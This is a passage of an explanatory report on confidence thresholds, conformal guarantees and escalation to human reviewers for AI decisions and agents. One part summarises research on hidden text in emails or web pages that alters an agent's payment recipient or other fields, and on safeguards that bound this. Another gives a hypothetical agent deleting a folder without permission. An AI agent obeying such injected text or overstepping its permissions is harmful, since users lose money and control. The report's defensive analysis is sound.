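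The categories can also be defined by the right answer. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, sets that never include "fraud" can still have 99% coverage. To prevent this, the insurer compares the new claim's score for "fraud" only with the scores of calibration claims that were fraudulent. It checks every other possible answer the same way, so it doesn't need to know the right answer to the new claim. But if only ten of 1,000 calibration claims are fraudulent, that is too few for a 95% target. The method then has to put "fraud" in every set, so almost every claim would go to a person.

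Dividing the data raises the escalation rate even when the groups are equally difficult. If the insurer splits its 10,000 labelled claims into 20 groups of 500 with the same proportions of errors, the acceptance rate at a 6% target falls from 80% to 50%, as in the earlier comparison of sample sizes. For all 20 guarantees to hold simultaneously with 95% probability, the insurer must divide δ by 20. The bound at the 0.98 threshold then rises from 4.2% to 5.9%, just inside the 6% target.

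Groups can overlap, as when a customer over 70 makes a flood claim. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a cut-off for each group and applies the most cautious one from the case's groups, so a case that belongs to many groups tends to get a large prediction set. The method works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. If the groups are all the possible neighbourhoods of similar cases, and each case has more than twice as many features as there are labelled cases, no method can do much better than the 99.5% approach.

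*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible requirement, in which the gap between coverage and its target must average zero after weighting each case by a function h(x). If h is 1 for flood claims and 0 for all others, flood claims must be covered at the target rate. The insurer could also choose functions that change gradually with a customer's age. It has to limit which functions it includes, because the impossibility result would apply again if the requirement had to hold for every possible function.

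#### A hierarchy of groups for language models

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried to reduce the drawbacks of small groups by arranging groups in a tree. The narrowest groups might each cover one subject at one level of difficulty, and the broadest contains every question. Each group with at least 30 calibration cases gets its own threshold. If a question fails its narrowest group's threshold, or that group has none, the system tries the next broader group.

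One study tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using a separate threshold for each group eliminated these failures for two of the models in 500 trials, but the acceptance rate fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same two models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the target in some group.

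The fallback weakens the protection because a difficult question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold of a broader group, where the guarantee is an average over several kinds of question. The method also tests 100 candidate thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes the binomial test, without correcting for the number of tests, so the stated failure probability is not fully proven.

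### When escalation makes a group worse off

A single threshold can also increase the error rate in a group that already has the most errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets where earlier researchers had found that models relied on a misleading feature. In photographs of celebrities, for example, most blond people are women, so a model may use gender to predict hair colour. Jones and colleagues defined each group by the correct answer and the misleading feature, trained ordinary classifiers without group labels, and then raised the confidence threshold.

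| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

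Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy tended to be blond men, who made up 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs, and the more confident the model was about them, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, escalating half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the X-rays, the worst group was patients with fluid around their lungs but no chest tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed.

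Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. A threshold τ escalates every case with a margin between −τ and τ. For the symmetric margin distributions they studied, including the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy on a group's remaining cases if the group's accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if the group's accuracy starts below 50%.

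Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for 90% of cases and on −0.25 for the other 10%.

| | Accuracy with no escalation | Accuracy with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 84% | 96% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% |
| All cases | 80% | 91% |

The threshold escalates half of all cases and raises overall accuracy by 11 points. In the small group, however, it escalates a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

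A group can also fall behind when its accuracy starts above 50%. Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with a benchmark that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them evenly across groups. In the invented example, this benchmark would raise the small group's accuracy to 65%. For the worst group to match the benchmark at every threshold, it must satisfy

(density of other groups at zero confidence) / (density of worst group at zero confidence) ≤ (error rate of other groups) / (error rate of worst group).

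The model's confidence has to be low more often in the group where it makes more errors. If the worst group has a 25% error rate and the others 5%, cases with almost no confidence must be at least five times as common in the worst group. If the groups' margins follow bell curves that differ only in their centres, the worst group never does better than the benchmark.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known misleading features and strengthened the misleading feature in the X-ray data, so their study shows that the harm can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. They also measured only the AI's accepted answers, so a group with many escalations could still do well if people decide those cases correctly.

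The best remedy they tested changes the model instead of the threshold, using a training method called group DRO that minimises the loss in the worst group rather than the average loss. With these models, raising the threshold improved the worst group's accuracy about as fast as the benchmark did, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO needs group labels for the training data. Separate thresholds are harder to apply to these groups because nobody can tell whether a new photograph belongs to the "blond men" group without knowing the right answer. Mondrian prediction sets avoid this problem by testing each possible answer against its own category.

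In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) proposed adjusting an existing classifier's output to meet limits on both disparities and abstention. They report that moderate abstention rates removed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The adjustment uses only unlabelled data, which avoids the cost of labelling. But such data show only how often each group receives a given decision, not how often that decision is wrong, so the method can't ensure equal error rates.

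Later work has looked at who gets escalated. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models are often most uncertain about under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing disparities. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured escalation rates for a model that tracks what school pupils know. With a single threshold set to escalate about 20% of cases, rates were similar by gender (19–22%) but rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The study attributes the increase to the difficulty of the cases. Equalising the rates would require separate thresholds, and would leave more errors among older pupils if their cases really are harder.

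### Rare, high-risk fields in an agent's actions

AI agents act by filling in the fields of software commands, such as the recipient, amount and message of a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes one of these fields. A safeguard that limits the average rate of harmful changes across all fields can meet that limit and still fail on the recipient field, because many harmless fields lower the average.

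If a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, an average limit of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p for that type. Fields that name a recipient or other target made up about 12% of the data, so a 1% average limit allows harmful changes to about 8% of them. Keeping their failure rate to 1% through the average alone would require an average limit of 0.12%. In one test with a 10% average limit, the overall failure rate was 2.9%, but the safeguard let through every attacked target field.

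Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control separately to each type of field, assuming that fields of the same type are exchangeable. With n calibration fields, the lowest limit they can certify is 1/(n + 1). They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials, which is too few. They therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee that covers credentials is again an average over the whole pooled group.

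The tests replayed recorded runs of six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a 2% limit, harmful changes reached at most 0.3% of target fields for every model. But agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the system rejected every flagged command, compared with 27.4% under an average limit and 35.1% with no safeguard. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones raised completion to 25.2%. In these replays, the agents could not respond to a rejection, so completion rates in real use might differ.

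Even the limit for one type of field applies to an average over attacked and unattacked fields. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85–94% of target fields, so the averaging made little difference. If they targeted only 1% of fields in real use, a system could meet a 1% limit even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields.

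### Estimating reliability near a single case

Instead of using fixed groups, a system can estimate how often the AI was right on the calibration cases most similar to the new one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, with the same three debating models as in the Conformal Social Choice study. After each of four rounds, the system summarises the debate in two numbers, which are the highest average probability and its lead over the second highest. It then finds the k calibration questions with the most similar numbers and calculates

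L = (share of the k questions answered correctly) − b − √(log(12/δ) / 2k).

The allowance b covers differences between the neighbours and the new question, and the last term covers chance. The system tries k = 128, 256 and 512 and uses the highest L. If that L reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if no round reaches the threshold, the question goes to a person.

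The guarantee limits wrong automatic answers as a share of all questions. The user's limit has to cover the chance that the calibration fails (3%), information lost in the summary (2%) and the remaining risk of error. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data. The base error rate is for answers after the final round.

| Dataset | Base error rate | Budget | Acceptance rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong automatic answers, share of all |
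|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 83% | 9.4% |

Every budget is higher than the base error rate, so the models could have answered every question after the final round and still stayed within budget. The guarantee did not require the low error rates they achieved. Wang and colleagues describe the budgets for MuSR and GPQA as a sign of too little data, not as recommended settings.

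The budgets are so large because of the formula's allowance for chance. With δ = 3% and 512 neighbours, that allowance is 7.6 percentage points, so L can't exceed 92.4% even if the models answered all 512 questions correctly. Using so many neighbours also makes the estimate less local. On BIG-Bench Hard, 512 is more than half of the roughly 960 calibration questions available for the search.

When Wang and colleagues tuned a plain confidence threshold to accept the same share of questions as the local method on the first four datasets, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the local method's. They argue that their method has the advantage of turning a stated budget into a rule before deployment. However, they chose each budget by trying different multiples of the base error rate on labelled training data, which is also a form of tuning for each task.

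The local guarantee requires b to be large enough and the summary to lose little information, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. With a 2% allowance, the chance of a right answer in any accepted debate can be at most two points below the average for debates with the same two numbers. The insurer's 0.90 band would fail this test badly, because the AI is right on 90% of all claims in the band but only 72% of the flood claims. Wang and colleagues' checks can expose a poor summary but can't prove that a summary is good enough.

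## Does the guarantee hold when data change and agents act in many steps?

A certified threshold can stop working when the mix of cases changes, even if the AI and the threshold stay the same. Suppose, as before, that the insurer's 0.90 band contains 2,000 motor claims with 20 errors and 1,000 flood claims with 280. A wet winter then triples the number of flood claims, while the AI's error rate on each kind of claim stays the same. With the threshold still at 0.90, the AI now decides 10,000 claims and gets 960 wrong, so the selective risk rises from 5% to 9.6%.

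Most of the guarantees described so far fail in this winter. The conformal proof requires the new case's score to be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, but claims with poor scores are now more common, so the new score is more likely to be above the cut-off. The binomial bound requires the calibration claims and the new claims to come from the same distribution, and conformal risk control requires the new case to have the same expected loss as the calibration cases.

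A model update can also break a guarantee, because claims that score 0.90 under the new model may have a different error rate from those that scored 0.90 under the old one. This is the easiest problem to fix because the right decisions on the old claims haven't changed. The insurer can run the new model on those claims and set a new threshold, provided the developer didn't train it on them.

Users who adapt are harder to deal with. If fraudsters notice that the AI approves small theft claims without a person reading them, they will submit more of them. The threshold then causes the data to shift, and a recalibrated threshold works only until the fraudsters learn the new one. An AI agent can also cause a shift, since each action it takes affects what it sees next.

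### Giving more weight to relevant calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It assumes that the features of a case determine the chance of each answer in the same way as before, and that only the frequency of those features has changed. Each calibration case gets a weight:

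w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was in the calibration data).

The insurer sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order. The cut-off is the score at which the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new case, which goes at the end of the list because its score is unknown. If the weights are exactly right, set coverage under the new mix is at least 1 − α.

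Suppose the calibration data contain 900 motor claims and 100 flood claims, and the new claims are half motor and half flood. Each motor claim gets a weight of 0.56 and each flood claim a weight of 5. The cut-off now depends heavily on the 100 flood claims, so it is less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here instead of 1,000.

The weights usually have to be estimated, for example by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. This requires no labels, but errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Weighting cannot help if the new cases include motorcycle claims and the calibration data contain none, or if a new law changes which claims are valid.

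Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, dropped the assumption about what kind of change has occurred. The user fixes the weights in advance, often giving recent cases more weight, and the guarantee becomes

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i · d_i.

Here w̃_i is calibration case i's share of the total weight, and d_i, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

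Nobody knows the d_i in practice, but the formula shows how quickly a system can recover from a sudden change. Suppose each claim counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it. Immediately after the change, the guarantee is useless. After 100 new labelled claims, coverage could be up to 37 percentage points below the target, and after 300, up to 5 points below. Discounting older claims faster would shorten the recovery but leave less data, and even at 0.99 the effective sample size is only about 200.

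### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the cut-off after every case. The system uses a working miss rate α_t in place of the target α. Once the right answer is known, it updates the working rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger. A set that contains the right answer raises α_t by 0.00025. It takes 19 of these to offset one miss, so α_t stays level only if 5% of sets miss.

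The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over any period, the number of misses beyond the target equals the fall in α_t divided by γ. Since α_t stays roughly between 0 and 1, this excess can't go above about 200 when γ = 0.005. The miss rate therefore approaches 5% over a long enough period. This holds without any assumption about the data, even if someone chooses the cases to cause errors.

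A long-run average still allows a bad month, because easy cases loosen the rule. Suppose a dry summer has raised α_t to 40% when floods arrive. The month could then have up to 81 misses above its target before α_t reaches zero and every set includes every possible answer. An insurer with 500 claims a month could have up to 106 misses, or 21%, while one with 10,000 claims would have a miss rate of at most 5.8%.

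A larger step size limits the damage but makes the system erratic. With γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α_t from 5% to 0.25%, and the insurer would escalate nearly everything until a run of successes raised α_t again. The rule also controls the share of all prediction sets that miss, so the error rate among automated decisions can be higher.

### Kotte's transfer test

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on a much larger shift by calibrating them on one dataset and using them on another. Two of the three dataset pairs moved from finding names in news reports to finding them in social media or Wikipedia, and the third moved from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. Kotte tested up to six language models on each pair, for a total of 16 runs, each with a 10% target for selective risk.

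The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs, and the adaptive version also missed it in 14 at each of the seven step sizes tested. In the runs that met the target, the system accepted almost nothing. The table shows five of the runs.

| Datasets and model | Base error rate | Selective risk, fixed | Selective risk, adaptive | Escalation rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media, Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 52% | 53% | 1% |
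| News to social media, Ministral 8B | 44% | 19% | 14% | 75% |
| News to social media, Qwen2.5 72B | 40% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| News to Wikipedia, Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 34% | 44% | 33% |
| Trivia to Google questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

Kotte attributes the failures to the base error rates, which ranged from 40% to 84% on the new datasets. At those rates, the floor on escalation for a 10% target is 33% to 82% of cases. But a high floor doesn't explain why the adaptive version escalated 10% of cases or fewer in half of the runs.

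Kotte's update rule may explain these results. As printed, it lowers the confidence threshold after an error, so the system accepts more answers when it is making mistakes. Gibbs and Candès's rule does the opposite. The table's results fit the printed rule, since in several runs the system ended up accepting nearly every answer, with an error rate close to the base rate. The test is therefore weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference.

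A corrected version would probably miss the target too because, as Kotte explains, the rule steers wrong automatic answers towards 10% of all cases. The selective risk is therefore above 10% whenever the system escalates anything.

Adaptive thresholds did better on gradual shifts. Kotte split the datasets in their original order, so that later items differed somewhat from earlier ones. Fixed thresholds then missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, and adaptive thresholds missed it in 1.

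### A running bet that a threshold is safe

An insurer may want to check its error rate after every claim and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The binomial bound isn't valid under such repeated checks, but an anytime-valid guarantee is, because it holds at all times at once. Khosravi and Huo (2026) developed such a guarantee for selective risk in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical language model, updates it weekly and has a contract limiting the error rate on released answers.

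The method places a running bet against the claim that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that its error rate is α or higher. The bet starts with a balance of 1. Whenever the threshold would accept an answer, the balance is multiplied by

1 − λ · (wrong − α),

where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet, set before the result is known. With a 5% target and λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the balance by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. At 10% it is 0.975, so the bettor loses on average, and at 2% it is 1.015.

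By Ville's inequality, a balance that doesn't grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 5%, a balance of 20 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the threshold is unsafe. Khosravi and Huo run 15 bets at once, one for each candidate threshold, and divide δ among them, so each balance has to reach 600. The system then uses the loosest threshold that has passed.

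A threshold can take a long time to pass because the paper's formula for λ makes small bets when the target is low. With a 5% target and δ = 5%, a threshold with no errors needs about 2,300 accepted answers, and one with a 2% error rate needs about 6,500. With the largest bet the method allows, the threshold with a 2% error rate would need about 550, but the same bet would tend to lose on a threshold with a 4% error rate, which is also safe. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data before deployment.

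#### What the certificate assumes

The theorem assumes stability, though it doesn't require exchangeable data. A high balance disproves the claim that a threshold has been unsafe the whole time, but it doesn't show that the threshold is safe now. In the basic version a certificate is permanent, so if the insurer certifies 0.90 during a dry summer, 0.90 stays certified when floods arrive, even if it is no longer safe.

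Khosravi and Huo's method assumes that the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter while a certificate is in force. In one of their live tests, the estimated threshold became stricter three times in eight rounds. Another version cancels all certificates at set times and starts again, which takes roughly 100 to 400 cases each time. The method also assumes that looser thresholds never have lower error rates.

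The bound is the target α plus a margin that shrinks as the system accepts more answers. The paper doesn't give the constants, but the margin must be large at first. Even a standard bound for a single check allows 12 percentage points above the target after 100 accepted answers, and a bound that holds at all times is looser. A hospital whose contract sets a 5% limit from the first day would have no proof that it complies.

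#### The experiments

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics, with base error rates of 5% to 34%. They chose a target error rate between 5% and 25% for each set. The method accepted between 29% and 72% of answers, and its running error rate never exceeded the target in ten repetitions of each test.

In five live tests, the researchers retrained the model between rounds on its own correct answers. The method accepted at least half of the answers and stayed within its targets, which ranged from 15% to 40%, in all 100 repetitions. But the repetitions replayed the same recorded answers in shuffled order. Shuffling removes much of the change over time that the test was meant to include, so the repetitions are weaker evidence about drift than they may appear.

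The hardest tests arranged the questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders.

| Method | Orders with any breach of the target | Orders where it accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn then Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Conformal Selective Acting was the safest of the ten methods compared on these orders, but in more than half of them it achieved this by escalating everything. The last column therefore contradicts the abstract, which describes it as the only method that stayed within its target and kept accepting answers in every test.

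Kotte built a similar monitor and ran it on the 16 transfers from the earlier test. It never exceeded the target, because it stops accepting answers when it can't certify them. On two easier tasks, it accepted 65% to 97% of cases.

#### The need for an automatic check

Conformal Selective Acting requires a check of every answer, including those the system withholds. In the paper, an automatic verifier does this, for example by checking a dose against a rule or a result against an answer key. The guarantee covers only the errors this verifier detects.

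If the verifier works instantly and needs no answer key, the hospital could block every answer that fails the check and would not need a threshold. The method is more useful when the verdict comes later, for example from a laboratory result. Khosravi and Huo allow for delayed verdicts, but an insurer whose only verifier is a claims expert would have to pay the expert to read every claim.

### Nobody labels the decisions the AI makes alone

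If reviewers see only the escalated claims, the insurer never learns the AI's error rate on the claims it decides itself. Suppose reviewers find that the AI was wrong on 620 of 2,000 escalated claims. That count would be the same whether the AI made 400 or 900 errors on the rest. Complaints reveal some of those errors, but customers who are refused money complain far more often than customers who are paid too much.

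The remedy is to send a random sample of the AI's own decisions to experts. The sample has to be random because decisions that someone picks because they look suspicious will have a different error rate from the rest.

The number of audits the insurer needs depends on the change it wants to detect. The next table gives approximate numbers for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change.

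| Usual error rate | Error rate after the change | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 220 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 4,400 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,200 |

Auditing 220 of the 8,000 claims the AI decides each month would add 11% to the reviewers' 2,000 cases. The audits would usually reveal a doubling of the error rate within a month, but by then the AI would have made about 400 extra errors. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% within a month would more than triple the reviewers' workload. A small insurer could combine several months of audits, but would notice the change later.

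The insurer can audit some types of claim more often than others. If it audits 10% of flood claims and 1% of motor claims, it has to count each audited flood claim as 10 claims and each audited motor claim as 100 when it estimates the overall error rate. Auditing flood claims more often is worthwhile if the insurer expects them to contain most of the errors.

Random audits can also supply the verdicts for a running bet. Khosravi and Huo prove that their guarantees still hold if the system checks each case with probability π and divides the result by π, but certification can take up to 1/π times as long. If the insurer audits 3% of claims, certifying a threshold that needs 2,300 checked claims would take about 77,000 incoming claims, or more than nine months of automatic decisions.

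Adaptive conformal inference also needs labels, since it can't update α_t until someone establishes the right answer. An insurer that learns the outcome of a claim six months later would be adjusting its threshold to conditions from six months earlier.

### Agents that act in many steps

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice the steps depend on one another, so the chance can range from 1%, if the errors always occur together in the same runs, to 20%, if no run has more than one error.

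To keep the failure rate at or below 5% regardless of how errors at different steps are correlated, the agent needs an error rate of at most 0.25% per step. With the binomial bound, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 1,197 accepted cases without an error for each step.

Another weakness of calibrating each step separately is that changing the threshold at one step affects the next. For example, a stricter threshold at step 3 changes which cases reach step 4 and what the agent sees there, so the calibration data for step 4 no longer match the cases that reach it. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks, but it requires people to label the right action at every step.

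#### Dividing the error budget between turns

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, studied language models that search for documents or use tools over several turns before answering. Their method, MiCP, decides after each turn whether to stop. They point out that calibrating each turn separately gives no guarantee for a system that may stop at any turn. It can also take a lot of computation, since sampling three answers at each of five turns could mean following 3⁵ = 243 paths.

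At each turn, MiCP samples several answers and measures their entropy. The model stops if the entropy is low enough. The danger is that the samples agree on a wrong answer before the right one has appeared, so each turn t has its own budget α_t, the share of such questions on which the model may stop. The budgets must satisfy

Σ_t (1 − c_t) · α_t ≤ (1 − c_final) · α,

where c_t is the share of remaining questions the model can answer at turn t, and c_final is the share it can answer at some point. With a 10% target and c_final = 80%, the right-hand side is 0.02. If the model can answer half of the questions at the first turn, a budget of 2% for that turn uses up 0.01 and leaves the other half for later turns. Zhou and colleagues choose the split by trying many combinations on separate data.

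MiCP's final prediction set can include "Can't Answer", which could serve as the signal to escalate. For at least 1 − α of questions, the set should contain the right answer if the model ever sampled it, and "Can't Answer" if it didn't. Zhou and colleagues report that MiCP reached this target coverage with fewer turns and smaller sets. As with other prediction sets, coverage doesn't limit the error rate among the single answers that the system accepts without escalation.

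#### Calibrating on whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a whole run of an agent as one case. Each step j gets a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, for example from a check on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. The score for the run is

S = 1 − Π_j (1 − S_j),

and the system accepts the run if S is below a threshold. In the calibration data, auditors or automatic checks establish whether each step really failed. The method then uses conformal risk control to choose the loosest threshold at which accepted runs that failed make up at most α of all runs, on average.

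The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof only compares whole runs. The runs themselves must be exchangeable, which they would not be if the agent kept a memory between runs or edited a database that later runs read.

Checking whole runs also catches failures that don't show in the final answer. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the system accepts 20 wrong answers and another 50 that look right but are based on the wrong customer's file. The failure rate is 2% if only final answers are checked, but 7% if whole runs are. Opoku and Banahene report that in their tests, which included simulated drift and a live agent, calibrating on final answers could miss such failures, while calibrating on whole runs kept the risk below the target.

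As with conformal abstention, the bound doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs. The score also rises with the number of steps, so the system may escalate long runs simply because they are long. For example, a run of 100 steps that each score 0.03 has a total score of 0.95. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since a 1% target requires at least 99 audited runs, which is nearly 2,000 steps if each run has 20.

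To handle drift, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one and report the effective sample size. A low value means the threshold is based on only a few comparable runs.

#### Dividing the risk between models in a cascade

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model in a cascade like the one in *Trust or Escalate* its own share of the error budget. A model's contribution to the total error is the number of wrong answers accepted from it, divided by the number of all questions. The budget can be split this way because at most one model's answer is accepted for each question, so the contributions add up exactly to the total.

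The method sets the thresholds on one part of the data, chooses between budget splits on another and tests each model's contribution on a third. If any model exceeds its share of the budget, the system doesn't use the cascade. Testing the models separately also shows which one failed, which a single test of the whole cascade would not do.

Sun and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks against a single threshold test for the whole cascade. Wrong accepted answers fell by 1.33 to 2.00 percentage points, and final accuracy rose by 0.67 to 2.00 points. On one benchmark, the cost of running the models fell by 30%. But the error budget in this comparison was 45% of all questions, far above what an insurer could accept, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform under strict targets.

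If every model rejects a question, the cascade still returns the most confident answer, and the risk calculation counts that answer as zero risk. An organisation would have to send those questions to a person for the bound to cover all automatic answers.

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train a rule that chooses between a small and a large model over up to four rounds. They recalibrate after training because a threshold fitted to an earlier version of the rule may not suit the final one. The same applies to any agent whose escalation rule changes later steps.

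| Approach | What must be exchangeable | What the target limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each step | Cases that reach that step | Error rate at that step |
| MiCP | Questions | Share of questions whose set lacks the right answer or a needed "Can't Answer" |
| ToolChain-CRC | Whole runs | Accepted runs that fail, as a share of all runs |
| Compositional risk control | Questions | Accepted wrong answers, as a share of all questions |

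### Errors and unauthorised actions

All of these triggers respond to doubt about a kind of error that someone has defined and labelled. They don't establish whether the agent was allowed to act. An agent may be 99% confident, and correct, that deleting a folder will free enough disk space, even though nobody gave it permission to delete anything. If the calibration labels record only whether the task succeeded, this run counts as a success and loosens the threshold.

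An organisation could label unauthorised actions as errors and calibrate on those labels, but this would still allow violations at some average rate. A fixed permission check is more suitable for actions the organisation never wants an agent to take alone. If the insurer wants a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, the payment system should enforce that limit regardless of the AI's confidence.

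## Do people correct the cases they are sent?

A bound on selective risk covers only the decisions the AI makes itself. If the AI decides a share A of all cases with selective risk R, and reviewers err on a share h of the cases they receive, the error rate of the whole system is

A · R + (1 − A) · h.

With the threshold at 0.90, the insurer's AI makes 400 errors on the 8,000 claims it decides and would have made 620 on the 2,000 it sends to people.

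| Reviewers' error rate on escalated claims | Reviewers' errors | Total errors in 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 |
| 5% | 100 | 500 |
| 25% | 500 | 900 |
| 31% | 620 | 1,020 |
| 40% | 800 | 1,200 |

If reviewers get 31% of their cases wrong, the insurer pays for 2,000 reviews and ends up with as many errors as if the AI had decided every case.

An insurer can easily underestimate h by testing its reviewers on ordinary claims. The reviewers described earlier, whose error rate rises as the AI's confidence falls, would err on 6.4% of a random sample of claims, which suggests about 127 errors in 2,000 reviews. But the escalated claims come from the two bands where the AI is least confident, and the same reviewers err on 336 of them, or 16.8%. The total is then 736 errors instead of the expected 527.

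Many published estimates leave out how often people correct the errors they are sent. Bachar and colleagues, for example, count every escalated error as caught in their cost figures for content moderation. How often people catch the errors depends partly on whether they receive the case alone, with the AI's answer, or with a prediction set.

### Handing over the case alone

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on images that an AI had escalated. People had to say whether an animal was present in images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In the data used to set the escalation rule, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the AI on 97.2%. The rule escalated about 1% of images, and the AI was right on only 57.7% of those.

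The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 escalated images, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. People given no information about the AI were right on 58.4% of the images, when guessing would have given 50%. People who did not see the AI's answer were right about half the time on images it got wrong, where the insurer would most need them, compared with 66% on images it got right.

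Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred.

Clinicians reacted less favourably to a similar message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and the clinicians decided which to treat. They did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition. For the other group, the system hid the scores that were likely to mislead and showed a message that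 the model deferred to the clinician.

The results below cover only the conditions with scores the system would hide. A false positive is an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative is a missed treatment.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's scores, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

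Hiding the bad scores removed the extra false positives, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without AI. That increase was statistically significant, though the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

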